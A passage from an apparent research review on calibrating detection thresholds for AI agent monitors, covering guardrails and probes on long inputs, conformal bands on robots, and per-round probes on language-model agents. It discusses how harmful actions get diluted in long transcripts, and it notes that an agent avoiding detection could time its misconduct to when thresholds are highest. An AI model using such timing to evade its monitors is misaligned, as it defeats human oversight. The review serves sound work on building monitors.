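| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 33% | 15% → 5% | 59% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 50% | 33% → 22% | 63% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 15% | 8% → 2% | 36% |

On these estimates, a threshold adjusted for length would win back between 30% and 46% of the lost detections. The rest is lost separation.

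Chen and colleagues also tested whether length or dilution lowers detection. They filled the whole document with copies of the harmful passage, so that the harmful share stayed the same as the document grew. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when neutral text surrounded a single passage. In six of the models, attention to the harmful passage dropped by a factor of three to five as neutral text was added. Dilution therefore accounts for most of the decline. If the same is true of agent monitors, the step number is a poor guide to the right threshold, because 50 steps with long outputs can dilute an action more than 200 steps with short ones.

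### Probes moved from short to long inputs

A probe produces a number for each token and then combines these numbers into one score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared ways of combining them in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the evidence is about misuse by users, not about what agents do. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts and kept it for long ones, which they made by adding code repositories to a request. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

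| How the probe combines tokens | Benign prompts flagged, short → long | Harmful prompts missed, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1% → 0.5% | 14% → 99% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 0.3% → 0.0% | 10% → 88% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.0% → 14% | 11% → 1.7% |
| Highest-scoring token for each of 20 learned features | 1.1% → 82% | 9.5% → 0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 0.7% → 1.2% | 8.6% → 3.0% |
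| Average weighted by attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% → 1.2% | 9.4% → 1.3% |

The same increase in length makes some probes miss nearly everything and others flag most benign prompts, depending on how they combine token scores. Suppose a probe averages the scores, and a request has 100 tokens that each score 5 points above the background. The request raises the average by 0.5 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.0006 in one of 900,000. A probe that takes the maximum score has the opposite problem, because each extra token is another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra check is when a monitor runs repeatedly. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, the probe would flag 0.1% of benign 1,000-token prompts and 59% of benign 900,000-token prompts.

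A higher threshold for long prompts would help the probes that use a maximum, and those that missed nothing could probably tolerate some increase before they start missing cases. The size of that increase depends on how well they still rank long prompts, which can't be determined from error rates at one threshold. Lowering the threshold seems very unlikely to help the plain average, because ordinary differences between code repositories probably change it by much more than 0.0006.

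Kramár and colleagues fixed the problem without a moving threshold. They averaged the probe's scores over short windows and used the highest average, which kept both error rates low on long prompts even though the probe was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. They also tested Gemini models as monitors, using written instructions instead of a probe. Length did not visibly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which missed 6% of long harmful prompts and 9% of short ones. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long ones and 11% of the short ones. The long and short harmful prompts came from different sets, so small differences between these figures mean little.

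### Repairing the monitor

When a monitor's scores no longer separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones, a developer has to change what the monitor reads or how it reads it. Martin and Roger tried reminding the monitor after each tool call to look for harmful actions. This raised detection of the obvious actions but did not help with the firewall cases when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. Running the monitor at several points in the transcript also helped, and more frequent checks helped more because some of them came soon after the harmful action. However, each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

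Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted harmful commands. It became much better at a nearly identical test but not significantly better at the firewall cases. Training it on artificial company logs made it worse at the firewall cases.

Yang and colleagues divided the monitoring between two models. The first reads the full transcript and writes a ledger, a neutral record of relevant facts such as who was to be paid and who was paid. The second sees only the ledger and assigns the suspicion score. In transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this division brought Sonnet 4.5's gap back above 1.5 points for most of the violations. All seven models improved at detecting spending from the wrong budget. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations. For split payments, the neutral wording sometimes removed what made the pattern suspicious.

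The comparison gave the ledger an advantage, because its first stage had a separate prompt for each kind of violation while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt. Knowing what to look for can help a lot even in short transcripts. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked language models to judge whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. Telling them to check whether the answer was the right kind of value, such as an address when the user had asked for one, raised their average accuracy from 59% to 84% without changing the length of the transcripts. Some of the ledger's gain may likewise come from its more specific prompts, and a developer who doesn't know in advance what an agent might do wrong would get less of that benefit.

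Splitting the text into pieces needs no such knowledge. Chen and colleagues ran guardrails on segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the document if any segment was flagged. They measured F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms. The average F1 of six guardrails dropped from 83 on the shortest texts to 40 on the longest without segments, but only from 85 to 79 with them. An agent monitor using this method could overlook misconduct visible only across several segments, such as a payment made in parts.

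Splitting a text into segments also increases the number of checks. A text of 32,768 words has 64 segments of 512 words. If each segment had a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, the monitor would flag 47% of harmless texts of this length. Chen and colleagues found that the best segment size varied with the length of the text, and they chose it separately for each range of lengths, with the option of not splitting.

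## Constant and time-varying thresholds compared on robots

Robot research has produced the most direct comparisons of constant and time-varying thresholds. A robot can attempt the same task hundreds of times, a monitor can score every step, and it is usually clear whether the attempt succeeded. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on up to 2,000 simulated runs of a single task. All of this evidence concerns task failure, such as a dropped tool or a badly folded towel, not misconduct. In this section, a benign run is one in which the robot completes its task.

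Most of these studies use a conformal band, which is a time-varying threshold that follows the usual course of the scores in successful runs.

### How to build a conformal band

The developer divides the successful calibration runs into profile runs, which show what normal scores look like at each step, and width runs, which determine how far above normal the threshold should be. The procedure has four steps:

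1. From the profile runs, calculate the average score μ_t and the spread σ_t at each step t.
2. For each width run, calculate (score − μ_t)/σ_t at every step and keep the largest value. This is the run's largest standardised excess.
3. Sort the n values from the width runs and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Set the threshold at step t to μ_t + q·σ_t.

Suppose successful runs average 0.2 early on, with a spread of 0.05, and 0.5 later, with a spread of 0.10. A width run that scores 0.26 early and 0.68 late has standardised excesses of 1.2 and 1.8, so it contributes the larger value, 1.8. If q is 2.5, the threshold is 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.325 early and 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.10 = 0.75 late. A score of 0.6 therefore raises an alarm early in the run but not late.

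A new successful run raises a false alarm only if its largest excess is above q. If the run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, that excess is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. With 99 width runs and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest value, and the new run has a 5% chance of ranking above it. Because the calculation uses the largest excess in each run, it limits the run false-alarm rate regardless of the number of steps or how strongly their scores are correlated.

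The spread can be something other than a standard deviation. In simulation, Xu and colleagues used the largest deviation from the average at each step, after leaving out the most extreme runs. In most of their tests on physical robots, they used the same spread at every step, so the threshold followed the average score at a fixed distance.

### Two simpler rules

A developer can set a constant threshold in nearly the same way, by taking the highest score in each calibration run and using the (1 − α) quantile of these maximums. This also limits the run false-alarm rate to α. The constant threshold is equivalent to a band in which μ_t and σ_t are the same at every step.

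Another option is to take a separate quantile at each step, so that 5% of successful runs are above the threshold at step 1, 5% at step 2 and so on. These pointwise thresholds limit the step false-alarm rate but not the run false-alarm rate, because different runs can cross at different steps.

The table continues the example, assuming four early and four late scores that are independent and normally distributed.

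| Rule | Early threshold | Late threshold | Run false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band | 0.325 | 0.75 | 5% |
| Constant, set on each run's maximum | 0.72 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Separate 95% quantile at each step | 0.28 | 0.66 | 34% |

The highest scores in successful runs nearly all come late, so the constant threshold is set by the late scores and would miss an early failure that scores 0.6. The band catches that failure, but some of its allowed false alarms are used on the early steps. Its late threshold is therefore 0.03 higher than the constant one, and it would miss a late failure that scores 0.74, which the constant threshold would catch. The band is the better choice here because it improves early detection far more than it weakens late detection. It would have almost no advantage if μ_t and σ_t hardly changed during the run.

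A band also needs more data. With n width runs, the highest usable q is the largest of their n excesses, and a new successful run exceeds that with probability 1/(n + 1). A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 width runs, plus the profile runs. On physical robots, Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% with between 12 and 23 width runs. With 12, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 7.7%. A constant threshold needs no profile, so every calibration run can go toward setting its level.

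### A band in place of a constant threshold

Xu and colleagues tested constant and time-varying thresholds with a score called STAC. A robot's policy, the model that controls it, typically plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again. STAC measures how much consecutive plans disagree about the period they both cover. The original version adds up the disagreement over the run and compares the total with a constant threshold. Xu and colleagues replaced that threshold with a time-varying band.

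The comparison covered four simulated tasks, each run under ordinary conditions and with the camera moved by 10 centimetres partway through. The figures before each arrow are for the constant threshold, and those after it are for the time-varying band.

| Task | Average steps to complete the task | Weighted accuracy | Average step of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg | 151 | 0.38 → 0.76 | 352 → 119 |
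| Nut onto peg, camera moved | 195 | 0.63 → 0.64 | 373 → 118 |
| Passing a hammer between arms | 469 | 0.43 → 0.45 | 655 → 313 |
| Passing a hammer, camera moved | 484 | 0.72 → 0.46 | 638 → 241 |
| Assembling a frame | 480 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 662 → 295 |
| Assembling a frame, camera moved | 505 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 675 → 304 |
| Can into bin | 116 | 0.31 → 0.22 | 384 → 306 |
| Can into bin, camera moved | 116 | 0.26 → 0.05 | 386 → 208 |

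Xu and colleagues report that the band did better in 13 of 16 comparisons. It had the better alarm time in all eight settings and the better accuracy in five, but average accuracy was 0.43 for both rules.

The accuracy figures also reveal little about false alarms. By the formula that Xu and colleagues give, weighted accuracy is

(share of runs that succeed) × (detection rate) + (share that fail) × (share of successful runs without an alarm)

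When most runs succeed, this score is close to the detection rate. At least 90% of the ordinary nut runs succeeded, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would score at least 0.90, well above the band's 0.76. The rise from 0.38 to 0.76 means the band detected about twice as many failures, but it could have done so by raising far more false alarms. For the can with the camera moved, a score of 0.05 means the band detected at most 6% of failures.

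The constant threshold raised alarms much later than the band did because a running total grows even when nothing is wrong, so a constant threshold has to be above the totals that successful runs reach by their end. A failing run whose plans are only slightly more inconsistent than normal can't reach that level until it has lasted about as long as a successful run. With the constant threshold, the average alarm came after the average completion time in all eight settings, by which point a simple timer could have raised it. The band compares the total at each step with normal totals at the same step, and its alarms came before the average completion time in six settings.

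This is good evidence against putting a constant threshold on a running total of unadjusted scores. It doesn't apply to CUSUM, whose allowance keeps benign scores from accumulating.

### Three rules on the same scores

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared all three rules. Its monitor, FIPER, scores how unfamiliar the robot's camera images are and how widely the policy's possible next movements are scattered. FIPER sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums are above their thresholds.

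Römer and colleagues tested the thresholds on five tasks. Simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. Physical robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. They calibrated the thresholds on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one, and averaged the results over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. They also tried a version that raised an alarm when either score was too high.

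| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm (share of maximum length) | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Both scores are high | Pointwise | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Either score is high | Band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
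| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Either score is high | Pointwise | 100% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Time-weighted accuracy gives more credit for earlier detections, so a failure caught 30% of the way through a run counts as 0.7. The score is the mean of two numbers, the average credit over all failures and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that never raises an alarm and one that always raises it immediately both score 0.5, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.65 is larger than it looks.

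When an alarm required both scores, the band detected 13 percentage points more failures than the constant threshold, and its false-alarm rate was 3 points higher. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, lowering the constant threshold to match the band's 16% false-alarm rate would increase its detection rate from 59% to about 64%. This is a rough estimate from averages over five different tasks, but it suggests that the band's shape accounts for more than half of its advantage. The band did not raise alarms earlier on average, but the extra failures it caught may have become visible late.

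The pointwise thresholds have the best time-weighted accuracy mainly because they are lower. By the same estimate, raising them until their false-alarm rate was 16% would reduce detection from 91% to about 77%, and alarms would come later. Whether their original setting is better depends on how common failures are. If 10 of every 100 runs fail, the original thresholds detect about two more failures than the band but raise false alarms on about 17 more successful runs.

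When either score could raise an alarm, the constant threshold was the best of the three. A harmless event at an unusual time can push one score above its band, and requiring both scores to be high prevents many of these false alarms. Römer and colleagues also chose the best rule separately for FIPER, each of its two scores used alone, and four methods from other researchers. By time-weighted accuracy, the constant threshold was best for four of these seven monitors, pointwise thresholds for three, and the band for none. They chose the rules using the test runs themselves, so the results show which rule suited each monitor in this experiment but may not predict the best rule for new runs.

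All the false-alarm rates in the table are above the average target of 5.5%. Most of the simulated test runs used changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size, to which the guarantee does not apply. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs for training and calibration, which tends to set thresholds too low. On the two physical tasks, a constant threshold above every score in the 10 calibration runs would still have a 9% chance of a false alarm on the next successful run.

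### How a monitor's design affects the choice

Time-varying thresholds are most useful when benign scores change during the run, and whether they change depends partly on how the monitor was built. FIPER, for example, sums each of its two scores over a window of recent steps. Early in a run the window contains only a few steps, so both scores start low. In the version with the best time-weighted accuracy, the windows were 25 and 50 steps long, but the chair task lasted at most 22 steps. Both scores on that task were therefore running totals for the whole run, which puts a constant threshold at a disadvantage.

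*SAFE* (2025) describes monitors for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One monitor adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at each step, so the score is still below 20 at step 20. A constant threshold of 20 could not raise an alarm by then, even for an obvious failure. The study used a conformal band, whose threshold can be much lower early in the run.

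Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a monitor in a way that should reduce the need for a time-varying threshold. Their training compares the highest score in each failed run with the highest score in a successful one, and penalises the monitor unless the failed run's score is higher by a set margin. A constant threshold works well when this condition holds. On average, the trained monitor's scores stayed low throughout successful runs and rose in failed ones, including on tasks absent from its training.

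Park and colleagues nevertheless used a band. In their example runs, the threshold was lower at the start and higher in the middle, where successful runs differed more from one another. It followed the phases of the task instead of steadily rising or falling.

Training can also make early scores low in runs that go on to fail. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used a training target that was 0 throughout successful runs and rose steadily from 0 to 1 in failed ones. Even a monitor that learned this target perfectly would give a failing run a score of only 0.1 a tenth of the way through. Detecting the failure at that point requires a very low threshold, which is practical only if successful runs score close to 0 at the same stage.

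*SAFE* provides indirect evidence for both approaches. With a time-varying band, its monitors could often detect a failure before the moment a person reviewing the video marked it. The study also measured how well the highest score in each run separated failed runs from successful ones, which is how runs are ranked under a constant threshold. On simulated tasks not used in training, the average AUROC was 0.78 for the version that adds up its outputs and 0.77 for a version whose score stays between 0 and 1. On unfamiliar tasks with a physical robot, no method exceeded 0.64. The study did not repeat the detection test with a constant threshold, so these results don't show how much the band contributed.

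### Aligning steps between runs

Setting a separate threshold for each step assumes that similar things happen at similar steps. Römer and colleagues note that this assumption fails when a robot needs two attempts to pick up an object, because everything afterwards happens later than usual. In their tests under unfamiliar conditions, the constant threshold raised fewer false alarms than either time-varying rule. They attribute this to runs in which the robot did subtasks in a different order or at a different pace.

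In an invented example, a monitor scores successful runs at 0.2, except during a 10-step grasp, when the score rises to 0.5. If the grasp falls at steps 31 to 40 in every calibration run, the time-varying threshold is high during those steps and low elsewhere. A new run in which the robot misses and tries again at steps 51 to 60 raises a false alarm, although its scores never exceed 0.5. A constant threshold just above 0.5 would not raise this alarm.

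Adding runs with different timing to the calibration set removes the false alarm but also the band's advantage. Suppose that, at any step in a long middle period, one calibration run in five is grasping. The average score in that period is then 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.12. Every run reaches 0.5 at some point, so each run's largest standardised excess is (0.5 − 0.26)/0.12, or 2.0, and the band becomes a constant threshold of 0.26 + 2.0 × 0.12 = 0.50 throughout the period.

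Liu and colleagues consider three ways to measure time when aligning runs: the raw step number, the share of the run completed, and a fixed number of stages with one threshold each. They combine each with either pointwise thresholds or a band, which gives six rules.

For example, in a normal run of 100 steps, a robot might grasp an object at step 30 and put it down at step 80. If a missed grasp adds 20 steps, the robot grasps the object at step 50 and puts it down at step 100 of 120.

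| Way of measuring time | Grasp in the normal run → delayed run | Putting the object down in the normal run → delayed run |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | 30 → 50 | 80 → 100 |
| Share of run completed | 30% → 42% | 80% → 83% |
| Four equal stages | Stage 2 → stage 2 | Stage 4 → stage 4 |

In this case, using stages fully compensates for the delay, but each stage's threshold must be high enough for the highest normal scores in that stage. With a single stage, the threshold is constant, so the number of stages determines how far the rule is from constant.

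A live monitor can't calculate what share of the run is complete, or stages based on that share, until the run ends, so it would need another measure of progress. It could use the share of a fixed time limit that has passed, which is equivalent to the step number, or count visible milestones, such as blocks placed in their boxes. Milestones would handle delays well, but the monitor would have to recognise them reliably, and a robot that fails early may never reach the next one.

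### Runs of different lengths

Römer and colleagues raise the related objection that a threshold can be calculated for a step only if enough calibration runs reach it. If only eight of 100 successful runs last until step 200, the average and spread at that step come from those eight, which are probably the runs in which the robot had the most difficulty.

Park and colleagues handle runs of different lengths by repeating the last score of each shorter run until all runs are equally long. The overall limit on false alarms still holds, provided new runs come from the same conditions, because the procedure treats every run alike. But the late part of the band is then based mostly on robots that have already finished. If their last scores were low and similar, the threshold is low too, and the score of a slow robot that is still working normally may cross it. For example, if 10% of successful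 runs are slow and half of those raise a false alarm, the run false-alarm rate is 5% even if no other successful run raises one. A developer who checked only the overall rate would not notice that the monitor raises a false alarm on half of the slow runs.

Another solution is to give every run of a task the same length. In the physical tests in *SAFE*, the robot continued for a fixed 200 to 500 steps, depending on the task, even if it had already succeeded. This makes the thresholds easy to calculate, but it doesn't work for an agent that should stop when its work is done.

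A developer can also use a band for the steps that most calibration runs reach and a constant threshold after that. The limit on false alarms holds as long as the developer fixes the threshold's shape using the profile runs and then sets its height from the largest excess in each width run, including the late steps. Inaccurate values of μ_t and σ_t can give the threshold a poor shape, which reduces detection but doesn't invalidate the limit.

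Elapsed time predicts failure even better in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, than in ALFWorld. *SAFE* notes that because LIBERO runs stop at success or at the time limit, a score that merely counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. It therefore calculates AUROC on LIBERO using only the part of each run up to the length of the shortest run on that task. Römer and colleagues similarly found that scores summed over the whole run detected failures late, and mostly because failed runs last longer. A comparison of threshold rules on such data may therefore favor the rule that makes the best use of elapsed time.

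### From robots to software agents

The robot results carry over best to AI agents when benign scores follow a shared trend across runs, such as a shift in level as transcripts grow. Correcting for such a trend works even if agents are doing different things at step 40 in different runs. A smooth trend also takes less data to estimate than a separate average for each step, because the estimate for each step can draw on scores from neighbouring steps.

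The results are less relevant to software agents where a band depends on the phases of a physical task. Two robots stacking the same blocks are usually doing similar things at step 40, but at that step one coding agent may be reading documentation while another is deleting old files. If these activities have different normal scores and come in a different order in each run, a band based on the step number flattens out, as in the grasping example. A threshold for each kind of action may then work better than one for each step. For example, it could allow a higher score when an agent opens a configuration file than when it edits a comment, at any point in the run.

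All five robot studies treat successful runs as normal. To detect misconduct, even in a repetitive software task, reviewers would first have to remove successful runs that broke the rules from the data used to set the threshold, because these runs would raise it at the steps where rule-breaking tends to happen.

A time-varying threshold could also let an agent that was trying to avoid detection wait to misbehave until the threshold is highest. In the worked example, a score of 0.6 raises an alarm early in the run but not late. A constant threshold removes this reason to wait, although an agent could still hide misconduct among steps that normally score high. The robot experiments can't show how large the risk from such timing is, because the robots didn't choose when to fail and weren't trying to avoid their monitors.

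## Separate thresholds for each round of a language-model agent

In the robot studies, one limit on false alarms for the whole run set the height of the entire band. A developer can also set a separate limit for each step. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for language-model agents, with a different threshold after each of the first six steps, which the paper calls rounds. Its monitor stops runs that it predicts will fail, so the evidence concerns task failure, as does everything else in this section.

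### Six checks on one run

In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the agents had up to 20 rounds to make an item by following recipes with several stages. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they had up to 10 rounds to find and buy a product that matched a request. Three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) each produced 800 runs per environment.

After each of the first six rounds, a probe trained for that round reads the model's activations at the last token of the action the model has just written and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The monitor stops the run if this estimate exceeds that round's threshold. The developer chooses what share of successful runs must pass every check. Ruan and colleagues call this share recall, and it equals 1 minus the run false-alarm rate. A target of 90% therefore lets the monitor stop one in ten runs that would have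 succeeded.

The share of successful runs that pass every check depends on how much the checks overlap in the runs they stop, as well as on their individual pass rates. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, together they pass 98% when they stop the same runs and 96% when they stop different ones. With six such checks, the share could be anywhere from 88% to 98%. It also depends on how many runs reach each check. If only a fifth of successful runs last until round 5, a check that stops 5% of those runs stops 1% of all successful runs.

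### The bound behind each threshold

For each check, the developer sets a required pass rate, which is the share of successful runs it must let through. Ruan and colleagues then choose the threshold using successful calibration runs and the Clopper–Pearson bound, which allows for the possibility that a small sample looks better than the truth. If a threshold would stop s of the n successful runs still going at that round, the bound is the pass rate p for which

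P(a check with pass rate p stops at most s of n runs) = 5%

The threshold is the lowest one whose bound meets the required pass rate. If the bound falls short even for a threshold that stops no successful calibration run, the check stays off. The table shows the effect of this rule for a sample of 114 successful runs, the size Ruan and colleagues use in their examples.

| Required pass rate | Fewest successful runs needed to switch the check on | Successful runs it may stop out of 114 |
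|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 5 |
| 95% | 59 | 1 |
| 98% | 149 | Check is off |
| 99% | 299 | Check is off |

The bound is conservative, so a check that must pass 95% of successes may stop fewer than 1% of the successes in the sample. In a test of a single check at round 1 with a required rate of 95%, the actual pass rates for the three models were 96.6% to 97.7%. A threshold set at a plain quantile of the calibration scores saved more tokens but passed only 93.3% and 94.0% of successes for two of the models.

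However, the bound assumes that the runs are independent, and the 160 calibration runs come from only 20 TextCraft tasks, with eight runs per task. If runs on the same task tend to get similar scores, the sample contains less information than 160 independent runs would, and the bound is too optimistic.

### Searching for the best allocation

Ruan and colleagues allowed six settings for each check, the five in the table and "off", which gives 6⁶ or 46,656 ways to divide the permitted false alarms among the rounds. They set the thresholds for each allocation on the calibration runs, then replayed a second set of runs to measure how many successes each allocation kept and how many tokens it saved. They chose the allocation that saved the most tokens among those that kept enough successes. If none kept enough, the monitor stopped no runs.

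With so many candidates, some will keep enough successes in the second set by luck. Ruan and colleagues therefore required each allocation to exceed the target by 2 percentage points. They tested this margin on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, using 20 random splits of the data. The margin reduced the number of splits that fell below the target on new runs from between 6 and 12, depending on the target, to between 1 and 4. It also reduced the savings by about one percentage point at a target of 90% and about ten at 95%.

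The margin does not guarantee that the monitor will meet the target. A developer who needs a guarantee can freeze the chosen thresholds, apply them to a fresh set of runs and calculate the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the share of successes that pass all six checks. If the bound is below the target, the developer should not use the monitor. The bound is valid however many allocations the developer searched, because they fixed the thresholds before examining the new runs. The savings reported below rely on the margin alone.

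### Equal and unequal allowances

Ruan and colleagues compared the searched allocation with two simpler ones. One required the same pass rate at all six checks, and the other used a single check at whichever round worked best. The table gives the share of generated tokens each allocation saved, averaged over 20 splits.

| Environment and model | Equal pass rates, 90% target | Best single check, 90% target | Searched allocation, 90% target | Searched allocation, 95% target |
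|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 8% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 22% | 35% | 17% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 6% | 30% | 47% | 27% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 19% | 36% | 21% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 8% | 55% | 42% |

The searched allocation saved the most on average in all six settings and at all four targets, which ranged from 90% to 97%. The share of successes it kept was within 2.4 percentage points of the target on average.

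The equal allocation did very badly. Stopping 8% of runs at random before they start would also save about 8% of tokens and keep 92% of successes. The small calibration sets are part of the reason. With 160 calibration runs, a required rate of 99% always switches a check off, and a rate of 98% switches it off unless at least 149 of the runs succeed and reach that round. The equal allocation therefore had to use 95% or less at every check, which can stop too many successes over six rounds, or stop nothing. With several hundred more successful runs, six checks at 98% or 99% would have been possible, and the gap might have been smaller.

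The cautious bound probably also limited the single check. At a target of 90% plus the margin, a monitor may stop 8% of successful runs. With 114 successful runs, a single check set to 90% may stop 4% of them, and one set to 85% may stop 9%, slightly over the limit. Several checks together can get closer to the limit. If a setting had only 35 successful calibration runs, even the loosest single check could stop just one.

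An equal allowance of false alarms at each round can require different score thresholds. Suppose that 5% of successful runs score above 0.80 at round 1, when the probe is unsure, and 5% score above 0.35 at round 4. An equal allowance of 5% gives thresholds of 0.80 and 0.35, while a constant threshold of 0.80 would stop 5% of successful runs at round 1 but almost none at round 4. The results from Ruan and colleagues are evidence against spreading false alarms evenly over the rounds. They don't show that separate thresholds are better than a constant one, because the study did not test a constant threshold on the probes' scores.

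### When failure becomes predictable

The best way to allocate false alarms across rounds depends on when the probes can start to distinguish failures from successes. An early check can save more tokens because more of the run is left, but if the probe isn't yet accurate, the check uses up allowed false alarms for little benefit. On TextCraft, the AUROC at round 1 was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. On WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.59, reached 0.90 at round 3 and later passed 0.92. Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance on WebShop for the first two rounds. A fixed rule about early and late thresholds would suit only some of these settings.

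These early signals are much stronger than those from the research agents described earlier, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.60 halfway through a run. One difference is the monitor's input. Ruan and colleagues also tried a monitor that used only the token probabilities, output length and error messages so far. It was barely better than chance at round 1 and became useful around rounds 3 and 4, when more than a third of runs had already ended. With a 95% target on WebShop, it saved 10% of Qwen3-1.7B's tokens, compared with 42% for the probes. Adding these inputs to the probes did not improve them.

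The tasks were also short and the models small. The AUROC of 0.86 after one action may partly come from detecting how hard the task is. Ruan and colleagues kept all runs of a task in the same split, so a probe could not memorise individual tasks, but it could still learn to recognise difficult kinds of recipe. Difficulty is probably less useful for predicting misconduct, which can also happen on easy tasks.

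### A harder test with fewer successes

Ruan and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, to test the method where the signal is weaker and successes are rarer. Two models each completed 477 runs on 120 tasks.

| Model | Successful runs | Early AUROC | Tokens saved, 95% target | Successes kept, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 250 | 0.82 | 10.7% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 106 | 0.76 | 2.4% | 97.4% |

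Ruan and colleagues describe this as failing safely, because the monitor stops very little when it has little evidence. That fits the Qwen3-1.7B result, where a fifth of the successful runs is about 21, barely more than the 19 needed to switch on even the loosest check. But the bound depends on the number of successful runs, not on the quality of the probe. With plenty of successful runs and a useless probe, the checks would switch on and stop runs more or less at random, up to the permitted limit. Also, for Qwen-2.5-7B, the average share of successes kept was slightly below each of the four targets.

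### How many runs a guarantee needs

The certificate is limited by the number of successful runs available for it. Even if the monitor stops none of n successful runs, the highest share that the developer can certify with 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

However good the probe is, 114 successful runs allow a guarantee of at most 97.4%. A 98% guarantee requires 149 successful runs, and a 99% guarantee requires 299. If only 22% of runs succeed, as with Qwen3-1.7B in ALFWorld, collecting 299 successes takes about 1,350 runs.

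These are minimum figures, because a useful monitor will stop some successful runs. With 114 successful runs, the monitor can stop at most five and still meet a 90% guarantee. A monitor that truly lets 92% of successful runs finish would stop about nine and would probably fail the test. It would need more than 600 successful runs to have an even chance of passing.

The same formula applies to monitoring for misconduct if the n runs are benign. Benign runs are usually easier to collect than successful runs on a hard task, but the limit on false alarms may be much stricter. To certify that a monitor stops no more than one benign run in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 benign runs with no false alarms.

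### Elapsed time as part of the score

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate classifier for each step of agents running on a laptop, but used only one of them in any given run. This single check reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 15% to 20% and stopped fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to check at every step and detected substantially more failures at the same false-alarm rates. Ruan and colleagues' experiment also found an advantage in checking several times.

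Wang and colleagues' own monitor, FailFast, watches coding agents as they fix software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. Each run has at most 100 steps, and FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 because early scores are noisy. After that, it combines the predicted outcome, estimated progress and the share of the step limit used so far into one score and compares it with a constant threshold. This worked better than a threshold on the predicted outcome alone.

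When the threshold on such a score is constant, the predicted chance of failure needed to exceed it changes during the run. Suppose the monitor adds 4 times the predicted chance of failure to 2 times the share of steps used, and counts a step as alarming when the total exceeds 4. In a 100-step run, the predicted chance of failure must be above 90% at step 20, but only above 50% at step 100.

Failing runs tend to last longer here too, so the table compares FailFast with a rule that uses only the step count, at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

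| Agent | Failures detected, FailFast | Failures detected, step count | Tokens saved, FailFast | Tokens saved, step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 35% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27% | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 18% | 16% | 12% |

For the weakest agent, FailFast detected no more failures than the step count did, but it detected them sooner. A falling threshold therefore acts partly as a timeout on these tasks.

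*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a constant threshold on a score from recent steps, set using the highest score in each successful calibration run. Its coding agents ran on newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At step 5, the monitor's AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.65, so the strong early signals in TextCraft may not be typical. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a 5% target, the threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed to the difference because they were checked more times.

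### A learned stopping policy

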